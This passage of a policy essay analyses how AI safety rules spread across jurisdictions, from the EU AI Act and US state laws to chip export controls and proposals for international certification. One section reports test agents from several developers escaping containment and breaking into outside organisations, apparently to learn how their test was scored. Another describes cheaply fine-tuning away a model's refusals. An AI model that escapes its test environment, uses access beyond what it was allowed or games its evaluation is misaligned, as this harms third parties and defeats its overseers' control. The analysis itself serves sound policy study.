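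A company with a foreign headquarters isn't necessarily citing the Act by choice, either. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but an American company that sells AI in Europe must follow it for those sales. The percentages don't distinguish such companies from any that follow European rules where they don't have to.

A company can also cite the Act in its annual report without complying with it, just as firms joined the voluntary environmental codes without polluting less. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of the companies in the foundation's data carry out no AI impact assessments, and only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. The sample also covers companies in every sector, so most of them presumably use AI but don't build frontier models.

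*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an event study published by the International Monetary Fund, looks for unusual movements in share prices around the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Share prices did better at companies that had both a deeper presence in the EU and faster growth in AI hiring. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or earlier experience of compliance, and company size, foreign exposure and lobbying didn't explain it.

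The study's interpretation is that experience with European regulation is an asset when a new European rule arrives. This fits Vogel's account of the California effect, in which a strict rule helps firms that are better prepared for it than their rivals. Those companies also earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less presence there. But the 2021 proposal was published more than a year before ChatGPT, and lawmakers added specific duties for general-purpose models only later. The share prices therefore reflect what investors expected from an earlier version of the law, and they don't measure whether any company's AI became safer.

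Other governments have not copied the AI Act as readily as they copied the EU's privacy law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that had come closest to copying it, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as another country where legislators have borrowed from the Act. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the EU's influence less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

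### What a developer can change for one market

A safety test of an AI model costs the same whether the model has ten million users or a billion, so a developer that tests a model for Europe saves nothing by limiting the tested model to Europe. A carmaker, by contrast, pays for a catalytic converter in every car and saves money by leaving it out of cars for lenient markets. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the tests the EU requires cost $50 million and that a developer earns $2 billion a year in Europe. The developer will pay for the tests, and customers in Brazil will then get the tested model at no extra cost to the developer.

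A developer can easily confine other duties to one region by showing different screens or applying different filters to users with European internet addresses. The table sorts the Act's main duties by how easily a developer could do this.

| Duty | What it applies to | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Service | Yes, by changing what they see |
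| Mark AI-generated images and text | Mostly the service | Usually |
| Watch for misuse and block dangerous requests | Mostly the service | Yes, although developers also train some refusals into the model |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Model | No, because the results hold wherever the model runs |
| Respect copyright in training | Model | Only by training a second model |
| Protect the model from theft | Every copy of the model | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
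| Report serious incidents | Company | Yes, by telling only European officials |

The duties attached to the model are therefore the most likely to benefit people outside Europe. They include testing and security, which probably matter most for catastrophic risks. But finding that a model is dangerous doesn't make it safe. A developer that responds by adding a filter can switch it off for customers elsewhere. Some American firms similarly responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

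A developer can also release a model in the United States first and finish the European requirements later, losing a few weeks of European sales. Americans would then use the model before the developer ran any tests that it did only for Europe. The delays GovAI counted show that this is practical, although few of them were related to safety tests.

Some rules define the customer in a way that makes it hard to restrict a product for only some users. In 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* explains that the controls technically applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended public access to Fable for everyone, including Americans, "to ensure compliance". A developer can guess a user's country from an internet address, but not their nationality.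 The episode also shows how much power a developer's home government has. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models from Europeans.

### Harm from models under test

Control over market access gives a government the most influence over products that companies want to sell in its market, but AI models can also cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when agents running on two of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

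Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, in which its models had gained access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after finding information online and guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Commission therefore has no authority over incidents during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed Commission official who reads the exemption more narrowly. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. A court may have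 to decide which reading is correct.

Even if the Commission wins, its reading works better for punishing a developer after a break-in than for inspecting the test beforehand. The prospect of a large fine should make developers more careful, but it is a weaker safeguard if one escape could do more damage than any fine could make up for.

The difficulty is that examining a finished model doesn't show how well its tests were contained. Two developers could produce identical models, one using a sealed network and the other a careless connection to the internet, and a European official who examined the models couldn't tell which was which. The United States had the same problem with imported shrimp, and dealt with it by looking at how foreign fleets fished.

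The EU could similarly bar a developer from selling any model in Europe unless outside inspectors confirmed that it tested all its models safely, including those it never meant to sell. The FAA's ratings of whole countries work in much the same way. But a developer that kept its best models for its own use and sold little in Europe would have less to lose from being barred. The Act would also still exclude purely military systems.

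Access to the European market already seems to bring some cooperation. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies may have done so partly to protect their reputations, but they also knew that the Commission was days away from gaining the power to fine them.

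### American states as strict markets

California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* lists Illinois's laws on biometric data and AI in employment among the state rules that companies still have to follow. Those laws mostly concern how businesses use AI, so a company can comply in Illinois and act differently in other states.

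A developer will probably apply the California and New York duties nationwide, because complying state by state makes little sense. Reporting within 72 hours satisfies both states' deadlines, and anyone can read a safety plan published for California. However, California's law leaves much of the plan's content to the developer, who could apply a weak plan nationwide as easily as a strong one. Besides its market, California has leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they are headquartered there.

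There is little direct evidence on whether these laws have changed developers' safety work nationwide. The industry mostly describes conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). When requirements conflict in this way, companies have no strictest rule to follow. He warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. This is possible, but his association's members would benefit if Congress believed it.

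Large technology companies have lobbied Congress for a single national AI standard that would override state laws. California needs a federal waiver for its car rules but not for its AI law, so opponents of the AI law need Congress to override it by statute or a court to strike it down. The Senate rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) reports that supporters failed to attach an override to either the budget law or the defence law in 2025.

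In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can already override laws like Colorado's. Neither an order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, but the pressure may have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". This somewhat resembles a race to the bottom, but the pressure on Colorado came at least as much from lawsuits and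 the federal government as from competing states.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check every six months that they followed them, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The audit requirement made the draft stricter in that respect than California's law, which doesn't require outside audits.

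Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people better than the federal law. Congress had passed neither version by the end of that month.

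If federal law sets a minimum, a strict state can still produce the California effect, because developers may find it easiest to follow that state's standard everywhere. If federal law sets a maximum, no state can require more in the areas the law covers, however large the state's market.

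## Whether AI development can move to countries with weaker rules

A developer that moves abroad must still follow the AI Act's rules on models sold in Europe, but it could avoid rules about how models are developed and tested. For example, if a government required developers to test dangerous models only on sealed networks, a developer could try to run its tests in a country without that rule.

### What would have to move

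To train an AI model, a developer needs chips, a data centre with a large power supply, skilled staff and a company to own the model, which is a file.

| What would move | How hard it is to move | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Easy to ship, hard to buy in large numbers | The United States, through export licences, and the few countries that make them |
| Data centre and power | Impossible, though the next one can go elsewhere | The new host government, or the company's home government |
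| Staff | Slow, because people have homes and families | The staff themselves, and immigration officials |
| Legal seat | Mostly paperwork and tax | The home government, if it can block the transfer or sale of the company |
| Trained model | Minutes | The company that holds it, until someone publishes or steals it |

Governments have the most control over chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that Nvidia accounts for about 40% of capital spending by the major cloud providers and about 80% of capital spending by other operators of AI infrastructure (The National, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, 2026). Capital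 spending also covers land, buildings and power equipment, so Nvidia's share of spending on chips must be higher.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that these features make compute a better control point than data or algorithms. Officials can count chips and refuse to supply them, and a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

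Most large AI data centres are in the United States. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that the country had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China had 15%. Their list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so these shares are rough.

The next data centres could be more spread out. Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt campus, which will include a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Nvidia and others. The Saudi company Humain wants more than six gigawatts by 2034. A column in the Brazilian magazine Veja, *Trump quer os data centers em casa. E o Brasil com isso?*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that five large American companies will invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1.2 trillion in 2027, much of it in data centres. Companies growing this fast choose new sites every year, whereas a steelmaker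 may reconsider its location only when its furnaces wear out.

A small company can move its legal seat and key staff within months. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore. The move was more likely a response to American limits on investing in Chinese AI than to any safety rule. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls. A government can therefore still scrutinize a company's deals after the company has left.

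The model is the easiest part of AI development to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a commercial connection of ten gigabits a second could send abroad in about 13 minutes. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that required export licences for the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration formally removed the licence requirement for parameters in November 2026.

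### Renting computers abroad

A developer can train a model in another country without moving there, by renting chips in a foreign data centre and running them over the internet. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the data online would have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there containing Nvidia chips that it could not legally have imported into China.

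A developer that rents computing capacity in another country avoids most of the moving costs that keep other industries in place, because it has no building to pay for. It may still need to pay more per hour or wait for capacity. In principle, a fairly small difference in rules could lead it to train abroad.

Whether an AI developer can avoid a country's rule by moving its work abroad depends on what the rule covers. If the rule applies to data centres in the country, the developer can avoid it by renting them elsewhere. If it applies to every developer based in the country, wherever they rent, the developer would have to move its legal seat as well. If it applies to anyone who sells to the country's residents, the developer would still be covered after both moves if it kept selling there.

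### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they may not import. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, filed a new rule on advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits by using data centres in third countries.

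Part of the rule depends on where the chips go. Chips sent to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these five countries without a licence if their suppliers send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, though other law firms' summaries leave this out.

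The other part applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch calculation, puts it at about 750 of the older H100 or H200 chips. The two figures are consistent if the newer chips are a little over twice as powerful.

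The rule anticipates several ways round the limit:

- **Splitting the work.** Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Using an intermediary.** The limit also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.
- **Changing customers later.** A data centre that already has its chips needs permission before it starts providing this much compute to Chinese companies.
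- **Not asking.** If a foreign data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule applies based on a company's ultimate parent. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American-owned data centres aren't exempt from this part of the rule. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

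Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The government will decide applications case by case.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, for the five newly listed countries, officials will also consider how well each government controls exports and how far it cooperates with the United States. This resembles the FAA's assessments of foreign aviation authorities, except that a country risks losing access to chips rather than to a market. Host governments may already be adjusting. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Chiara Spina, a business professor at Insead quoted in The National, thinks the UAE could gain an advantage by investing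 in data centres that prove extremely safe.

The conditions concern who uses the chips, not how carefully anyone trains or tests a model. The United States could in principle make safe testing a condition too, since the data centres would need the same chips. But chip controls were designed to hold back a rival, and safe testing needs that rival's cooperation.

The rule may not survive a court challenge in full. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over that service. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the bureau has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

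China objected the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its own law to dealings between China and other countries. That description is partly fair, because a Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may now need permission from Washington, even if no American takes part in the deal. The United States can demand this because the company will want more chips.

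### Trump's threat to data centres abroad

The day after the rule took effect, President Trump said of American companies, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then added that they could but would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he admitted he had not yet told his own officials. He gave no rate or date, but said he would not let a planned data centre in Finland go ahead. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them".

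A tax like this would partly contradict the export rule, which makes it easier for American companies than for others to receive chips in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. It would also affect much more than the training of frontier models. According to Prokerala's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company needs data centres near its customers for everyday services such as video streaming and business software. He distinguished these data centres from the facilities used to train the most advanced models.

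The proposal seems to have gone no further in the following two weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not discussed the details with Trump. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) still described it as a threat on 23 November, as did The National three days later. In Canada, where Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have large projects, former policy adviser Jaxson Khan told Riehl that he expected the threat to pass (*Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada*).

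On 3 December Trump signed a law that makes it easier to build in the United States. ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026) describes shorter deadlines for challenging projects on environmental grounds and limits on who can sue, and mentions no tax on building abroad. The government presented the law partly as a way to compete with China. This comes fairly close to a race to the bottom in environmental rules, though the law was also meant to lower electricity bills, and it requires new data centres to plan for the cost of the extra electricity they need.

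### Whether safety rules have moved anything

The best-known moves abroad are not good evidence that safety rules drive AI development out of a country, because they have other explanations. Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia because of export controls. According to Veja, companies choose data centre sites mainly for cheap energy, water, land and closeness to customers. The Gulf states also offer a great deal of money.

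It also isn't good evidence that they can't, because safety rules have so far cost developers very little. The five companies in Morgan Stanley's estimate will invest an average of $160 billion each in 2026. If the tests a government requires cost $50 million, as assumed earlier, they would add about 0.03% to that. The price of electricity matters more. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual bill by about $88 million.

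Many of the rules also apply to sales, and developers can't avoid those by relocating. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, partly by warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would also cover companies based elsewhere if they did business in California. The governor vetoed it, so neither claim was tested. Developers have stayed in California under the milder law the state passed later, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a costly one.

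A rule that delayed a new model would show more clearly whether developers will move. If the model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost $3 billion, or 60 times as much as the tests. Studies of polluting plants found large movements in the few industries where compliance was expensive and moving was cheap. Moving AI development is already cheap when developers rent computers, and a strict rule on training or testing could make compliance expensive. The lack of movement so far therefore shouldn't reassure governments much.

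### Models that anyone can download

A rule based on location depends on officials being able to find the developer or the computers. Open-weight models make this harder, because once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it in any country. Neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies.

The new users can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues took the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further until it rarely refused. They used one processor and spent less than $200. A government could require the developer to build in refusals, but it would have little control over whether users later removed them.

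Export controls on chips do little to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a Chinese developer released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and fits on one server with eight H200 chips. A data centre could therefore run more than 90 copies for Chinese customers without exceeding the new American limit of about 750 such chips.

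How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average gap of about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by three quarters. Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of open-weight models, since a developer can train for well-known tests without making its model equally good at other work. The later estimate is now more than a year old, and a few strong releases on either side could change the gap.

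If the lag is three months, a rule that stops a closed model from leaving a strict country may delay the worldwide availability of something similar by only about three months. That delay could still be useful if software companies used it to fix weaknesses the model had found, but it would do little against dangers that take years to prepare for. To do more, a government has to act before an open-weight model is published, which it can do only if the developer is within its reach. The most capable open-weight models often come from Chinese developers, so American or European rules on publication would not cover many of them.

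### Training in many places, with less compute

Compute is a good control point partly because the largest training runs have needed thousands of chips close together. Companies have already loosened this requirement. In 2023, Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, using its own fast network. A company that can do this could split a training run across several countries, but each site would still be large and easy to notice.

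Training over the ordinary internet would be harder to detect. The chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, so slow connections would leave them idle. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that eight groups of chips could work separately for long periods and communicate 500 times less, with little loss of quality. They tested this only on small models, with up to 400 million parameters.

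The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/170 of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The method works, but this run was far below the frontier. The American rule would probably count such sites as linked if a Chinese company used them together. Officials would still have to discover that the customers renting a few dozen chips each in different countries were the same company.

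Better training methods are a more serious problem for compute controls. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. That is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. On 750 similar chips, the same run would take about five months.

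The next table starts with a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today. It assumes that this number keeps halving every eight months, and that each of 750 H100 chips does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same performance | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 136 days |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 48 days |
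| 3 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 17 days |

After two years, the training would take 14 days if the compute it needs halved every five months, and 118 days if it halved every 14 months. The estimate of the halving time comes from past models, and progress could slow down. Developers also use better methods to build stronger models, so the most capable ones still need the largest data centres, and controls on compute can continue to restrict who builds such models first. These controls are much worse at keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach. To cover the same ability after two years, at the eight-month rate, the United States would have to cut its limit to an eighth, or about 94 H100 chips, a number that many universities and ordinary companies could own.

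## Whether rival states can agree on common AI safety rules

If one government tightens its limits on compute, developers elsewhere can keep training with chips it doesn't control. Common rules would leave developers fewer places to avoid such limits. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, and each government fears that its own caution would benefit the other.

### A proposal to certify governments

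The most developed plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum safety standards and certify governments that enforce them, much as ICAO audits governments' supervision of airlines. It would work in four steps:

1. Each government licenses the development of large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. The suggested thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a model, a tenth of the EU's figure for its strictest duties, and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
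2. The IAIO checks whether the government has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them.
3. Certified governments ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.
4. A government may have to put these bans into its own law before the IAIO certifies it.

The fourth step is optional, but it deals with a common weakness of trade sanctions. A government that punishes another usually annoys its own importers, so it is tempted to leave the punishment to other governments. Under this plan the punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. But members would depend heavily on one another, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left, others might follow.

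The International AI Organization (IAIO) would inspect companies on behalf of any government that asked, which would help countries that can't afford their own experts. Governments with frontier developers would do their own inspections, so that the IAIO's staff couldn't pass secrets to rivals. But the IAIO would then know least about frontier developers, the ones it is most important to oversee. The FAA's mistakes over the Boeing 737 MAX show that it is risky for every country to rely on a manufacturer's home regulator.

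Trager and colleagues are encouraged by aviation, where accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. As with ICAO's own figures, nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the rules. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties failed to achieve their aims but that treaties on trade and finance did better. This supports their case less than it seems to, because a safety treaty enforced through trade is still a safety treaty. However, the review also found that enforcement provisions seemed to help other kinds of treaty.

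The plan covers only civilian AI. Governments would need a separate agreement for anything they build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

### Finding AI in a product

Customs officials could enforce the import ban against some products fairly easily and against others hardly at all.

| Import | How officials could tell where the AI came from |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sold by subscription | The seller is known and can name the model |
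| A robot with a model installed | The maker's documents and an examination of the software |
| A car that engineers designed with AI | The maker's word, or an audit of its design office |
| An open-weight model | Often nothing to stop, because users download it themselves |

Trager and colleagues compare the task to timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop. A sawmill can keep certified logs in a separate pile, but a design office can't easily show which of its ideas came from which model. A record of origin attached to a digital file works only if the software adds it and nobody removes it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

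A narrower ban, covering only AI services and products that contain AI models, would be more practical and would still threaten much of a developer's foreign income. But a factory in an uncertified country could use an unsafe model to design ordinary goods and export them, just as a manufacturer can avoid the EU's carbon charge by exporting washing machines made from high-emission steel instead of the steel itself.

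### Whether trade law allows the ban

Trade law probably wouldn't stop a well-designed ban. A government relying on the exception for health measures would have to show that its ban was necessary. WTO judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on an agreed international standard would probably meet this test, provided it actually reduced the danger.

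However, certifying governments instead of companies creates a legal weakness. The judges in the shrimp case objected, among other things, that the United States turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint. The IAIO could offer to inspect such developers individually, but they would then have less reason to press their government to improve.

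A government could instead invoke the security exception, which doesn't require proof that the foreign AI is unsafe. As with the EU's carbon charge, retaliation is probably a bigger worry than losing a case.

### Who could exclude the United States or China

Excluding a country from a market works best when the country depends on the market more than the market depends on its products. The FAA could freeze India's flights because Indian airlines wanted American routes and American travellers had other airlines to choose from. If European governments refused to certify the United States, their own companies would lose access to many of the best AI models. American developers would also lose European customers, so the threat would have some force. But President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fine on Google, and a ban would cost American firms far more than the fine. The Netherlands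 could withhold ASML's chip-making machines, but that is hard to imagine because the country relies on American military protection.

Chips give the United States more power over China, but it has already used much of that power for other purposes. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips out of rivalry. China could therefore accept the safety rules and still get no chips. To offer chips as a reward, the United States would have to give up part of the lead that its export controls protect.

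Access to chips may also be losing its value as a reward. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

Friendly governments could set common rules among themselves first and bring in other states later. They would agree faster and trust one another with more secrets. But a group without the United States would cover few frontier developers, and an American-led group that excluded China would give China more reason to see safety rules as part of the rivalry.

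### Adding rivalry to the game

In the two-government game described earlier, each government cared only about its own payoff, but rivals also want to stay ahead. Suppose each government subtracts r times the other's payoff from its own. If r is 0, it ignores its rival's payoff. If r is 1, it dislikes a gain for its rival as much as it likes an equal gain for itself.

Keep the earlier numbers and the penalty for losing market access. If both governments are strict, each gets 3. If one is lax and the other strict, the lax one gets 2 and the strict one gets 1. A government facing a strict rival therefore values its choices as follows:

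- Strict: 3 − 3r
- Lax: 2 − r

A government that switches from strict to lax rules loses 1 but makes its rival lose 2. It will accept its own loss if it sees enough benefit in its rival's. Strict rules are therefore the better reply only if r, the weight it gives that benefit, is below one half.

When its rival is lax, a government does better by 1 being lax than being strict, whatever the value of r. It should therefore be strict only if it puts the probability that its rival will be strict above 1/(2 − 2r).

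| Weight on the rival's payoff (r) | Value of strict rules against a strict rival | Value of lax rules against a strict rival | Probability of a strict rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | None is high enough |

Moderate rivalry still allows an agreement, but each government needs much more confidence in the other. A larger penalty would also help. It has to exceed 1 + 2r, where r is the degree of rivalry, so it must be above 3 when r = 1, compared with above 1 when the governments aren't rivals.

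The game leaves out accidents that would hurt both countries. Suppose each lax government adds a risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by A, on top of the harm already included. A government with a strict rival then does better being strict if r is below (1 + A)/(2 + A), which is two thirds if A is 1 and five sixths if A is 4. If A is large enough, a government does better being strict even when its rival is lax. At r = 0.5, A has to exceed 2 for this to be true.

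The last result holds only if each lax government adds its own share of the risk. If one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, a government can't prevent it by being strict on its own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, with some risks, a country that restrains itself alone falls behind and hardly reduces the danger. Both governments would then want an agreement, but only if each could see that the other was keeping it.

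Nobody has measured r, and it probably differs between officials in the same government, but there are signs that it isn't small. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

### What governments had agreed by the end of November 2026

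None of the existing arrangements combined a safety standard with inspections and a penalty.

| Arrangement | Sets a safety standard | Checks compliance | Penalises breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI testing institutes | No, but it develops common test methods | No | No |
| Paris Declaration | Not yet, but signatories promise a common framework | Partly, through independent evaluators | No |
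| San Francisco Declaration | No, it concerns supply chains | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | No | No, each side would report its own incidents | No |
| Shenzhen meeting | No published standard | No | No |

Government testing institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 under another name, with ten members that included the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan but not China. The members compare methods and have run joint tests. Their cooperation resembles that of the drug regulators in ICH, who agree on tests but make their own decisions. Unlike drug regulators, who can keep a medicine off the market, most of these institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model.

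The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is more ambitious. It commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (official text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, share information about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential channels.

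Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them considerable discretion to refuse. Finally, they promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise applies before release, when the EU's AI Act may not, but it can't cover copies of open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

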